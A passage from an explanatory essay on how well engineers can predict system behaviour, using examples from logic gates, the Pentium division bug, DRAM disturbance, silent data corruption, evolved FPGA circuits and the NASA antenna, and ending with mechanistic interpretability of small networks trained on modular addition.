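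With more than 0.4 V of noise, the guarantee no longer holds. An input of 1.4 V is neither low nor high, and the gate may respond to it in any way. If the result is a wrong bit, later gates restore it to a clean voltage, just as they would a correct one. Digital logic therefore removes small errors completely but can pass on large ones as wrong bits.

A circuit can restore signals only if it has gain, meaning that a small change in its input can produce a larger change in its output. In the 7400, the input ranges for low and high are 1.2 V apart and the output ranges are 2 V apart, so somewhere in the 1.2 V gap the output has to change faster than the input. Outside the gap, variations in the input have to have little effect on the output. Transistors can produce this response, which resistors and capacitors can't do alone.

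MIT OpenCourseWare stresses that "the world is not inherently digital" and that engineers make circuits behave digitally. They could use the same transistors to build an analogue amplifier, in which errors do accumulate. Designers choose to build restoration into a circuit, but nobody imposes it on a neural network during training, so errors in a calculation about a network can grow from layer to layer.

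### From one gate to billions of transistors

Engineers can combine gates safely if every gate obeys what MIT OpenCourseWare calls the static discipline. A gate must produce valid outputs whenever its inputs are valid. It must also come with a table giving the output for every combination of inputs and a maximum delay. When gates are combined, each input must connect to one output, an input of the whole system or a constant, and the circuit must not contain loops. Any circuit that follows these rules also obeys the static discipline, so it can serve as a part in a larger circuit.

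To find the output of the whole, an engineer follows the values from gate to gate. To find the delay, the engineer adds up the delays along the slowest path. A gate in the 7400 takes up to 22 nanoseconds to respond under the test conditions, so five in a row take up to 110. (Processors do contain loops, but designers put clocked storage elements in them and apply the rules to the logic in between.)

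Texas Instruments also states the conditions under which these limits hold. The supply must be between 4.75 and 5.25 V and the surrounding air between 0 and 70 °C, though a hardier version tolerates −55 to 125 °C. A low output can absorb 16 milliamps, and each input it drives can send back up to 1.6 milliamps, so one output can drive ten inputs. The 0.4 V limit holds even with the lowest permitted supply voltage, the weakest valid high input and the full 16 milliamps. A low output is typically 0.2 V.

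The gates on a modern chip are far smaller, and designers rely on a process design kit from the factory that will make the chip. The American manufacturer SkyWater has published one for its 130-nanometre process. To prepare a kit, engineers make test transistors, measure the current through them at many voltages and temperatures, and fit equations, called device models, to the results. Like strength tests on steel bars, these models describe the parts independently of any particular design.

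The kit may also include a library of standard cells, which are ready-made gates and storage elements. All About Circuits describes how engineers lay out each cell, characterise it, and generate the timing and power models that design software uses. The software can then estimate the delay of a path through thousands of cells without simulating every transistor again.

No two manufactured transistors are identical, so engineers repeat their simulations at "corners", which are extreme combinations of manufacturing variation, supply voltage and temperature. SkyWater supplies model files for typical transistors and for unusually fast and slow ones. If a chip works at every corner, its designers expect it to work in between. Transistors usually slow down as they get hotter, but at low supply voltages they can speed up instead, so engineers have to simulate both ends of the temperature range.

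Design rules keep the chip within the conditions that the models cover. For example, they set minimum widths for wires and minimum gaps between them. Software rejects any layout that breaks a rule, and a second program compares the layout with the circuit diagram to check that both describe the same circuit.

All this knowledge is specific to one factory's process, as SkillSurf's *Introduction to the PDKs* points out. SkyWater warns designers not to assume that results from other 130-nanometre processes will carry over exactly. SiliconCompiler's *Pre-Defined PDKs* describes ASAP7, a kit that Arizona State University developed with Arm Research for teaching and research. It has transistor models, layout checks and standard cells, but nobody can manufacture the resulting designs, so even a faultless timing analysis can't be checked against a real chip.

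Factories check commercial chips for conformity one at a time. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes two kinds of test. In a scan test, equipment loads chosen bits into the chip's storage elements, lets the logic run and inspects the result. In a system-level test, the chip runs actual programs. Testing a chip for more than a few minutes is usually too expensive.

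### The Pentium division bug

In 1994 Thomas Nicely, a mathematician studying prime numbers, found that three computers with Intel's new Pentium processor gave a wrong value for 1/824633702441, while his older computers gave the right one. The Pentium chips were built as designed, but the design contained an error.

*Intel's $475 million error* (2024) explains the fault in detail. The Pentium used a fast form of long division in base 4. At each step it had a remainder p and a divisor d, took the next digit q of the answer from a table, subtracted q × d from the remainder, and multiplied what was left by 4. If r is the ratio p/d, each step gives

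new r = 4(r − q)

The digit q can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, and the method works as long as r stays between −8/3 and 8/3. When r is 1.5, the table may hold either 1 or 2. The new r is then 2 or −2, respectively, and later digits make up the difference. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?*, an article from December 1994, calls this "somewhat self-correcting".

The correction works only for small misjudgements, much as a gate removes only small amounts of noise. When r is 2.6, the digit has to be 2, which gives a new r of 2.4. Five of the table's 2,048 entries held 0 instead of 2. With a digit of 0, the new r is 10.4, and later steps can't bring it back into range because no digit is larger than 2.

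The circuit reached those entries only after certain runs of digits, in about one of every 9 billion random divisions. A tester who tried a million random divisions would have had about a 1 in 9,000 chance of seeing an error, and would have needed some 27 billion for a 95% chance. When an error did occur, it was usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit. Intel found the bug in its own testing in May 1994, but the chip had been on sale since 1993.

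Intel calculated that a typical user would encounter an error once in 27,000 years. IBM, which sold Pentium computers but also had a competing processor, suggested that customers could encounter one every few days. Both companies were assessing the same faulty chip, but they assumed different input distributions (the possible inputs and the probability of each). *Intel's $475 million error* mostly sides with Intel, since Nicely seems to be the only person who noticed the bug in actual use. Intel nevertheless agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

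People still disagree about how the entries went missing. Intel blamed a script that had failed to copy five of them. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the table from microscope images and finds 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. All 16 lie along one boundary, which suggests that someone miscalculated it. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that engineers had shrunk a table inherited from the earlier 486, relying on a faulty proof that this was safe. His account is hard to believe, because the 486 divided by a different method and had no such table.

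Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar arithmetic units, diagnosed the fault from the chip's behaviour. From a list of failing divisions, he inferred that the Pentium divided in base 4 and worked out what kind of adder it used. He then wrote a simulation that reproduced the wrong answers and used it to identify the bad entries. He could do this largely because he already knew how engineers build dividers. Researchers who applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor gave up that advantage.

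The Pentium did badly on the second of the four questions. Intel's engineers had a rule for composing the steps of a division, and they wrongly believed it kept r within bounds. They fixed this by filling every unused entry in that part of the table with 2, so that no division could land on an empty entry and r stayed within bounds.

### What a machine-checked proof covers

The bug encouraged chipmakers to use formal verification, in which engineers prove that a design meets a specification and a computer checks the proof. For the divider, they would show that r starts between −8/3 and 8/3, and that each step keeps it within those bounds if it was within them before. r would then stay within bounds for any number of steps. To prove the claim about each step, they would check each of the 2,048 table entries against the whole range of remainders and divisors that can lead to it. The Pentium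 used 64-bit numbers internally, so those checks cover nearly 10³⁸ pairs of numbers, even ignoring their exponents, which is far more than random tests could cover.

In the mid-1990s, researchers working with AMD, Intel's main competitor, used a theorem-proving program called ACL2 to verify the division algorithm of AMD's K5 processor. Intel also expanded its use of formal methods, and by the time it released the Core i7 in 2008, its engineers used proofs instead of much of the usual simulation testing for the part of the processor that does arithmetic.

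Such a proof connects two descriptions, the design and the specification. If the specification is wrong or incomplete, the chip can do the wrong thing even when the proof is valid. The proof also assumes that the gates behave as ideal logic gates, which engineers have to justify separately using the device models and corner simulations.

A proof about a chip's logic can rule out only logic bugs. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) classifies these alongside other hardware faults. Logic bugs are design mistakes, like the Pentium's, that affect essentially every chip. Electrical bugs are also design mistakes, but they appear only at certain voltages, frequencies or temperatures. Manufacturing defects differ from chip to chip. Ageing wears out chips that were once sound, and stray particles can flip a bit in a chip that has no defect.

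A few years before the Pentium, some of Intel's early 386 processors occasionally got 32-bit multiplications wrong under particular conditions, because the layout left too little electrical margin. Intel still sold the faulty chips but labelled them "16 BIT S/W ONLY", which narrowed their range of validity to what they could do reliably.

### Disturbance between memory cells

A computer's main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the computer restores it, typically every 64 milliseconds. Programmers assume that reading from memory changes nothing and that writing to an address changes only the data stored there.

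*Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* (Kim, Daly and colleagues, 2014) showed that both assumptions could fail. Repeatedly accessing one row of cells could make cells in nearby rows leak charge faster, and some lost their data before the next refresh. This happened in more than four-fifths of the 129 memory modules tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013.

Manufacturers had known about interference between cells since the first commercial DRAM chip. They had improved the insulation between cells and screened finished chips for errors. But they also kept packing cells closer together and making them smaller, so each cell held less charge. Sibly and Walker found a similar pattern in bridges.

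The composition rule failed here too, though for a different reason than in the Pentium. It assumed that accessing a cell's neighbours would not affect the cell, which stopped being true after enough accesses. A proof about the memory's logic would have missed the problem because it would have relied on the same assumption.

Later work has mostly made the problem look worse. In *ColumnDisturb*, Yüksel, Olgun and colleagues (2025) note that chips from 2018–2020 can fail after about a tenth as many row activations as chips from 2012–2013. They also discovered a second kind of disturbance, which travels along memory columns and can reach as many as 3,072 rows, while the original kind reaches only a few neighbouring rows. In *Phoenix*, Marazzi, Razavi and colleagues (2026) found that the newer DDR5 memory resists disturbance better. However, The Hacker News' *RowHammer Attack* (2025) reports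 that one test produced errors in all 15 of its DDR5 chips, which dated from 2021 to 2024.

Many protective schemes count accesses to each row and refresh its neighbours before the count reaches a danger level. Researchers find that level by measuring how many accesses cause an error under the most harmful access pattern they know. *ScaleDisturb* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested a new pattern on 199 chips from the three major manufacturers, and many rows failed after fewer accesses than under earlier patterns. A threshold based on the earlier tests could therefore be too high. Adding a safety margin to existing schemes slowed the computer by 8.8% on average and raised energy use by 12.3%.

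An engineer who sets such a threshold is in much the same position as the tester with the log of lorries. Kim and colleagues could only hypothesise about how the disturbance reaches neighbouring cells, and Wang's and Yüksel's teams both still call for research into the underlying physics. Chips are among the best-understood objects people make, but where the mechanism is unclear, predictions about them depend on which conditions people have tested.

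### Chips that depart from their design

In silent data corruption, a program gives a wrong answer without any sign of an error. Mitra and colleagues, who studied it in Google's data centres, estimate that about 5,000 in every million processors and other computing chips have a manufacturing defect that the factory's tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500. About 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. That rate ranges from 318 to 1,857 across hardware platforms, and newer platforms are not clearly better. These are probably underestimates, because Google's own tests also miss some bad chips.

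According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers, "one in a thousand" is the share of chips that are defective, not how often errors occur. Mitra and colleagues report a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours under testing for processors they already knew to be faulty. That is roughly one every seven weeks for a single chip. A computation spread over 10,000 chips would include about ten faulty ones, so errors would be more frequent.

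Vavelidou and colleagues help explain why the tests miss so many. They modified ordinary programs to run instructions twice and compare the results, then ran them on more than 3,000 Google servers that were suspected or confirmed to be defective. On a bad chip, the same instruction with the same inputs could give two different answers, depending on what else the chip had been doing. The modified programs exposed 100 defective servers, and the new checks caught 39% more than the programs' original checks on their final outputs. Only one of the servers analysed produced its error when the researchers tested a single instruction alone. The others produced theirs only when running longer sequences of instructions, and sometimes only when running a whole program.

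This is a problem for anyone who hopes to establish a part's behaviour in isolation. Even if the standard cell's description is accurate, a defective copy of the cell can pass a simple test and fail in a busier circuit. The third question, whether the actual object matches its description, is the hard one for these chips.

A chip can also stop meeting its specification after it has passed its tests. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors that ByteDance had used to train language models. Only 25% of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared about a year after it. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. The model's error jumped at different points in several runs, while others ran normally.

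Zheng and colleagues blame ageing, and suggest that heavy use gradually changes the electrical resistance of the circuits. Mitra and colleagues also saw chips go bad after installation, but usually much too early for ordinary wear, so they suspect the chips were weak from the start. The two teams studied different hardware, and 23 processors are too few to settle the matter. Chip vendors can't always find the cause either, and when Google returned a selection of defective chips for analysis, the vendors could not reproduce any fault in 36% of them.

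Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of ByteDance's defective processors. When a training step goes wrong, the company's engineers now rerun that exact step on other processors and look for the first number that differs. They keep every random choice and the order of every operation the same across runs, so healthy processors of the same design should produce identical results, down to the last bit. Even a tiny difference therefore points to a faulty processor.

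## A designed chip studied from outside, and circuits produced by evolution

Tim Coe could diagnose the Pentium from a list of wrong answers because he already knew how engineers build dividers. Bridges and chips don't show whether design or this sort of prior knowledge makes a system predictable, because people both planned them and tested their parts separately. But researchers can study a designed object while ignoring what its designers knew, and a search program can produce an unplanned object from materials that physicists understand well.

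### A processor treated as a brain

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and a virtually identical chip ran Atari's early games console. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, studied the 6502 with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. They wanted to test those methods on a chip engineers understand so well that anyone can check the answers.

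Jonas and Kording used a simulation that tracks every wire and 3,510 transistors, and ran three games on it (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall). Neuroscientists often try to learn what a brain region does by seeing what an animal can no longer do once the region is damaged. They did the equivalent to each transistor in turn, forcing its input high so that it stayed on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture.

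Damaging any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games. Damaging any one of another 200 stopped two games, and for 186 others it stopped only one. Damaging any of the rest, about 45%, made no difference. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use. Jonas and Kording therefore call the finding about the 186 "grossly misleading", since someone who knew nothing about processors might conclude that the chip contained Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

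Suppose damage to one transistor spoils the carry from the fourth binary digit to the fifth. The chip then gets 8 + 8 wrong but 8 + 4 right. If Donkey Kong needs that carry before its first picture and the other two games don't, the test marks the transistor as specific to Donkey Kong. A fourth program will also fail if it needs the carry, even if it is nothing like Donkey Kong. Space Invaders might also have failed a minute later, but the test stopped at the first picture.

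Jonas and Kording therefore inferred, from how processors work, that the finding was unlikely to generalise to other games. (They had a fourth game, Asteroids, but used only the three that reliably produced images.) Researchers who ablate parts of a language model on one set of prompts also risk findings that don't generalise to other prompts.

Other methods also explained little. Some transistors switched at rates closely related to the brightness of the latest pixel, but the five shown in the paper had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions found some true connections but missed an obvious one. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing. But identifying these signals doesn't explain how the chip processes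 information.

### Could better methods have worked?

Jonas and Kording accept the objection that a brain isn't a processor, but they point out that the processor ought to be easier to understand. It has only one type of transistor and no randomness, and a researcher can alter anything in the simulation.

A better reply is that they applied the methods naively, as they also admit. They suggest the damage experiments would have meant far more if they had controlled exactly which code the processor was running. In the example of the spoiled carry, a researcher could write a program that only adds, and run it on all 65,536 pairs of eight-digit binary numbers. The errors would occur exactly when a sum needs that carry, so the researcher could look at the sums in a fourth game and predict whether the damage would affect it.

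Hypotheses would also have helped. If Jonas and Kording had used more of what engineers know, they could have looked for adders. Stanford's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* suggests that testing each module of the chip and combining the results with the wiring diagram might lead to a description that would satisfy an electrical engineer. But nobody knows what the modules of a brain are, or whether it has a hierarchy of them. *Neuroscience needs behavior* calls the experiment's result "sobering" and asks whether examining a processor is the best way to infer the processes that govern behaviour.

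Jonas and Kording draw the narrower conclusion that neuroscientists could understand a microprocessor, but not with their current approaches. This seems right, because their simulation was itself the product of successful reverse engineering. A group called Visual6502 dissolved the casing of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope, and traced the transistors and wires. The resulting simulation can run a variety of classic games. The group did not have to infer its rules from any game, because they already knew what a transistor does and how connected transistors affect one another.

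Predictions from the list of 186 "specialist" transistors depended on three games, while predictions from the wiring diagram and the known behaviour of transistors apply to any program run on the same chip. Neither required the plans of the engineers who had designed it decades earlier.

### A circuit that evolved on one piece of silicon

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a circuit that nobody had planned. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip made of many small cells. A memory sets which logic function each cell performs and which of its neighbours it connects to, so a computer can change the circuit by rewriting the memory.

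Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, describes a circuit evolved to distinguish square waves of 1 and 10 kilohertz. It had to put out a steady 5 V for one and 0 V for the other. It could use a 10-by-10 block of cells in one corner of the chip, controlled by 1,800 bits of memory. The task would be easy with a clock to time the waves, but Thompson provided none. Each cell passes on a signal in under 5 nanoseconds, while even the faster wave takes 0.1 milliseconds to repeat, more than 20,000 times as long.

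The algorithm began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. For each string, the computer set up the circuit it encoded on the real chip, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the circuit by the difference between its average outputs for the two tones. It then copied the best string into the next generation and made 49 more by recombining high scorers and changing two or three bits at random in each. No circuit in the first generation could do the task, but after about 4,100 generations the best one did it without visible error. The run took two to three weeks.

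Thompson froze cells at constant outputs to find out which ones mattered, and kept every freeze that did no harm. The working circuit used only 32 cells. Some cells mattered even though no chain of connections led from them to the output, and freezing one of these severely disrupted the circuit. He suggested that they acted through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, neither of which a circuit diagram shows.

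The circuit worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C to which it was exposed during evolution. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output was no longer steady for one of the tones. The circuit also depended on the particular silicon. Its score fell by about 7% when he moved it to another region of the same chip, and it also did worse on another chip of the same model.

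Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) had an even worse result in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* with an oscillator they evolved on a modern chip. On two other chips of the same model it produced nothing, and on a third it ran at a completely different frequency. They also made a simple oscillator by hand, connecting the cells one after another, and it worked on all four chips they tried, at frequencies between 9.4 and 9.9 megahertz. So the chips differed by about 6% on a circuit that people understood. Differences of that size, or others that the simple oscillator didn't reveal, were enough to make the evolved one fail.

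A circuit's mechanism can even extend outside the chip. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) reports that another evolved circuit, which was supposed to oscillate at a set frequency, instead worked as a radio, picking up the hum of a nearby computer and passing it to the measuring instrument. Presumably the circuit would have stopped working if someone had moved the computer.

Thompson explains why human designers don't produce such circuits. To design one on paper, they would need equations for the interactions of every piece of metal, oxide and silicon in it. Instead, they break a system into small parts, restrict how the parts interact, and repeat this at larger scales. Thompson, Layzell and Zebulum (1999), in *Explorations in design space*, propose that designers using conventional methods therefore never consider most possible circuits. The design rules and signal restoration of ordinary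 digital chips are restrictions of this kind. An evolutionary algorithm that scores only overall behaviour does not require circuits to follow them.

### What later analysis explained

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell later probed the tone discriminator in detail and found that its output changes only when the input drops from high to low. Within about 20 nanoseconds of the input going high, the circuit's loops settle into a fixed state and stay there until the pulse ends, after 50 microseconds for the high tone or 500 for the low one. Yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, the output is correct for the pulse's length. Something in the chip must record that length while the whole circuit seems to be inactive.

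They measured the power consumption, monitored internal signals and built a detector for very brief pulses, but found no activity. Neither a digital simulation of the circuit nor a copy they built from separate small chips could tell the tones apart, so the effect must depend on a property of the original chip that both versions left out. Their best guess was that some unintended capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse.

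The rest of the circuit made more sense. When the pulse ends, one part begins to oscillate in a way that depends on the pulse's length, and two other parts turn the difference in oscillation into a steady output. The delays between the parts are crucial. The unconnected cells all lie on or beside these signals' paths, so freezing them probably disturbs the delays.

This incomplete account did support one prediction about behavior the tests didn't cover. Some circuits behave normally for a long time and then abruptly change, and an algorithm that tests each candidate for only five seconds can't rule that out. In the tone discriminator, however, every pulse puts all the logic back into the same state, much as a gate restores a signal, so Thompson and Layzell concluded that the circuit was highly unlikely to go wrong in the long run. Their argument has a gap, because something must survive each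 reset for the output to depend on the pulse's length, but it still gives a reason for confidence that five-second tests can't provide.

### Evolving for a wider range

Thompson had already suggested making the circuit less fragile by scoring each candidate on several chips at different temperatures and supply voltages. He later built equipment to do this and, as Whitley and colleagues mention, called it the Evolvatron. He evolved the final population from the tone experiment further on five chips, held at the extremes of the conditions he wanted the circuits to tolerate. Some robustness evolved in four out of five cases.

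On its own, this is a wider set of tests. Chip designers also test under extreme conditions, but their simulations use models of individual transistors. Thompson had no such model of his circuit to explain why it should work between the extremes.

In a further experiment, Thompson and Layzell again varied the conditions and supplied a 6-megahertz clock signal, which the evolving circuits could use or ignore. The resulting circuit used the clock, and an ordinary digital simulator reproduced its behaviour exactly, although nobody had required it to follow digital rules. A likely explanation is that a trick that works on only one chip scores badly across several, so selection favoured effects that all the chips shared, many of which the manufacturer's digital description covers. This is only one circuit, and it still contained many brief internal signals that a human designer would have avoided.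 But it suggests that varying the conditions during evolution can push an unplanned object towards behaviour that people already know how to calculate, as well as widening the tested range.

### Odd shapes in a well-understood medium

The antennas on NASA's Space Technology 5 satellites, which flew in 2006, also came from an evolutionary algorithm. Each looks like a few bent paper clips stuck to a plate. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and Derek Linden evolved the shape by having a computer generate instructions for extending and bending wires, simulate the resulting antennas and keep the better ones. No engineer chose the bends or could easily say what each one is for.

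Engineers can still calculate how such an antenna will perform, because the simulation doesn't need the shape to make sense. It divides the wires into short straight segments. A current in one segment affects the voltage in all the others, and Maxwell's equations, the basic laws of electromagnetism, give the size of each effect from the segments' lengths, positions and angles. This produces one equation for each segment m:

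Vₘ = Zₘ₁I₁ + Zₘ₂I₂ + … + ZₘₙIₙ

Iₙ is the current in segment n, Zₘₙ is the effect of that current on segment m, and Vₘ is the voltage the transmitter applies there, which is zero except where the feed cable joins. The computer solves the equations for the currents and then adds up the waves they send out in any chosen direction. Physicists established these laws independently of this antenna, and the method works for frequencies and directions that were not used to evolve it.

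The calculation has limits. Near a sharp resonance, a small error in the length of a wire can matter a lot, but engineers can check for this by simulating slightly altered shapes. The satellite's metal body also reflects radio waves, so they can include it in the simulation or measure a mock-up. When the mission's planned orbit changed, the antenna had to radiate in different directions. The team changed the scoring and had a new design within about a month.

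In December 2024 Emir Ali Karahan, Kaushik Sengupta and colleagues described a similar approach to high-frequency radio chips. These chips contain metal patterns that guide, split and combine signals. Engineers usually start from a few familiar shapes, such as coils and straight lines, and adjust their dimensions. Karahan and colleagues instead used a computer to search almost arbitrary patterns. Even a 20-by-20 grid in which each square is either metal or empty allows about 10¹²⁰ patterns, far too many to simulate. So they trained a neural network on simulated examples to estimate quickly how a new pattern would affect signals, and used those estimates to guide the search. The method produced designs in minutes, including complete broadband circuits. Sengupta said that people cannot really understand the shapes, and that human designers still have to correct some of the method's mistakes.

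The neural network's estimate depends on the examples it learned from, so it could be badly wrong about an unusual pattern. A conventional simulation of the finished pattern is more trustworthy because it relies on Maxwell's equations and the measured properties of the chip's materials. An engineer can run this simulation on the few designs that survive the search, and so doesn't need to trust the network's estimates.

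### Design and known parts are separate

| | Prediction from known parts and laws | Prediction mostly from observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Designed** | The 6502, simulated from its wiring | The 6502, as Jonas and Kording studied it |
| **Not designed** | The ST5 antenna; Karahan's radio circuits; Thompson and Layzell's clocked circuit | Thompson's first tone discriminator |

The 6502 appears twice because the columns describe what people know about an object as well as the object itself. A researcher who looked only at which games failed got no help from the designers' intentions. An engineer with Maxwell's equations could still analyze the antenna, even though no one had planned its bends.

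Thompson's first circuit, the tone discriminator, doesn't belong on the left, even though Maxwell's equations govern it. Nobody had measured the stray capacitances and tiny manufacturing differences that those equations would need as inputs, and the available model of the cells was valid only if the circuit followed digital rules. Prediction requires a tested model of an object's parts and of every interaction that matters in the regime where it operates, which people have for the antenna but not for this circuit.

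This is partly because the antenna's algorithm scored candidates in a simulator and could select only for effects the simulator included, whereas Thompson's scored them on real silicon and could select for anything the silicon did. Even so, some of the many circuits that John Koza's group evolved in a respected circuit simulator couldn't be built, because they relied on impossibly high currents that the simulator allowed. Adrian Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem, with circuits that worked in hardware but not in simulation, so they began testing some of each generation in hardware and some in simulation.

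A trained neural network clearly belongs in the bottom row, but its column is harder to decide. Anyone with the weights can repeat its arithmetic exactly, so by that standard it is even better understood than the antenna. Training can exploit only this arithmetic, so the network has nothing like Thompson's unconnected cells, apart from slight differences in how processors round numbers.

However, the antenna's engineers only need to know how it performs in two narrow frequency bands and over a range of directions. Signal strength varies smoothly with direction, so calculating it at a few thousand points can be enough. A language model has too many possible inputs to cover this way, and a small change of wording can change its answer completely. To predict how it will treat a whole class of untried inputs, researchers need parts larger than a multiplication, equivalent to the adders and registers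 of the 6502, and rules for combining them. They have usually had to look for such parts by ablation and patching on chosen prompts.

For that purpose, a large network is closest to Thompson's first circuit. Both came from a process that optimised overall behaviour and did nothing to encourage separate modules. Thompson was not surprised that his circuit had none, and a network may not contain neat equivalents of adders either. But researchers have the same complete access to a network that Jonas and Kording had to their chip, and they can follow their advice to isolate one kind of computation. For example, they can train a small network only to add and test it on every sum it could be given.

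## Addition: a small network's algorithm and the methods of large models

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 neurons. They trained it to add modulo 113, which is like adding hours on a clock numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 40 + 90 = 17, because 130 is 17 more than 113. They trained the network on about 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and kept the rest for testing.

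The network soon got all the training sums right but failed on most of the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the others suddenly rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. To explain it, Nanda's team first had to work out how the finished network adds.

### Adding numbers as angles

The network represents each number as an angle. In the simplest version, the numbers from 0 to 112 are equally spaced around a circle, so 40 is at 127.43° and 90 is at 286.73°. These add up to 414.16°. A full turn leads back to the same point, so this is the same position as 54.16°, which is where 17 is.

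Inside the network, an angle takes the form of its cosine and sine, which give the position of a point on the circle. Adding two angles in this form requires two trigonometric identities:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 40 and 90, the first identity gives (−0.608 × 0.288) − (0.794 × −0.958) = 0.586, which is the cosine of 54.16°. The attention heads and neurons carry out these multiplications approximately. The network's last set of weights then gives each possible answer c a score:

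score of c = cos(w(a + b − c))

Here a and b are the numbers to be added, and w is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The right answer scores 1, and every other answer scores less.

The trouble is that some wrong answers score only slightly less. On the simplest circle, 17 scores 1 and 18 scores 0.998, so a tiny error could put 18 ahead. The network avoids this by using several circles at once, on which the numbers are in different orders. At frequency k, each step from one number to the next covers k/113 of a turn. This network used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 40 + 90, some of the scores are:

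| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

At frequency 14, the answer 25 scores almost as high as 17, because eight steps come to 112/113 of a turn. Frequency 35 puts 25 nearly opposite 17 on the circle. If all five frequencies had equal weight, no wrong answer would total more than 2.6, though the real network gives some frequencies more weight than others. Since the network picks the answer with the highest total, moderate errors in the cosines don't change its answer, much as a little noise doesn't change a logic gate's output.

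### Evidence for the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found this structure in the weights as well as in the outputs. Waves at the five frequencies accounted for nearly all of the final set of weights, and 433 of the 512 neurons mostly followed a single frequency. A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Replacing the scores with this sum cut the loss (a measure of error) on unseen pairs by about four-fifths, so the part of the network that the formula leaves out was apparently making its predictions slightly worse.

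The ablation results agreed with this. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's predictions markedly worse, while removing everything else improved them, reducing the loss by 70%. Jonas and Kording's transistor ablations had been hard to interpret because nobody could predict which transistors a fourth game would need. With the addition network, the researchers could test each ablation on every possible sum, and they could use their account of addition to predict which ablations should harm performance.

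A good record on familiar cases can be weak evidence of how a system will do on new ones. For thousands of passes through the training data, the network answered all of the roughly 3,800 training sums correctly but still failed on most of the others. The trigonometric identities hold for every pair of numbers, so once the network relied on them, there was no reason to expect the unseen pairs to be harder.

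The angles also began to appear well before the network's answers improved. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the five frequencies in earlier versions of the network, they saw the method forming from about the 1,400th pass. But they knew which frequencies to keep only because they had studied the finished network, and they couldn't predict when grokking would happen.

Finding the right algorithm in a network's weights doesn't guarantee that the network computes it accurately. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) examined networks that had learned from data with many wrong answers mixed in. Their neurons still followed waves that lined up as addition requires. Such networks got only 0.40% of sums right, but idealised versions built from the positions of their waves got 95.8% right. Anyone who predicted correct sums from the algorithm in the weights would have been wrong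 almost every time. This is a failure of conformity, the third of the four questions.

The algorithm carried over to other training runs. Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks in the same way, and all of them used angles, but each had its own frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The researchers also varied the modulus, the number of layers and the amount of training data. Every network that learned to add when trained with weight decay (a steady pull of all weights towards zero) used some version of the method, but the formula fit some networks better than others. A network trained on 80% of the pairs used only two frequencies, and the formula explained just 64% of the variation in its scores. So a researcher with a new network of this kind could expect to find angles but would have to measure the frequencies.

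### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and showed that changing a network's design could produce a different method. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some they fixed the attention heads so that each drew equally on every token. Heads that can vary their attention help a transformer multiply its inputs, as the identities require. Without such heads, the networks used a method that the team called the Pizza.

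A Pizza network starts from the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, 10 + 2 = 12, and the halfway point between 10 and 2 is on the line from the centre to 12. The numbers 4 and 8 also add to 12, and their halfway point is on the line from the centre to 6. Every pair that adds to 12 has its halfway point on this line between 12 and 6, and each other sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by identifying which line the point is on.

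This fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The point halfway between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, which is on every line, and so is the point halfway between 1 and 7, although the sums are 12 and 8. The formula for the Pizza's scores shows the same weakness:

score of c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre, which is zero for opposite pairs. With fixed attention, this formula explained 99% of the variation in the scores from a single circle, compared with about 75% for the Clock formula.

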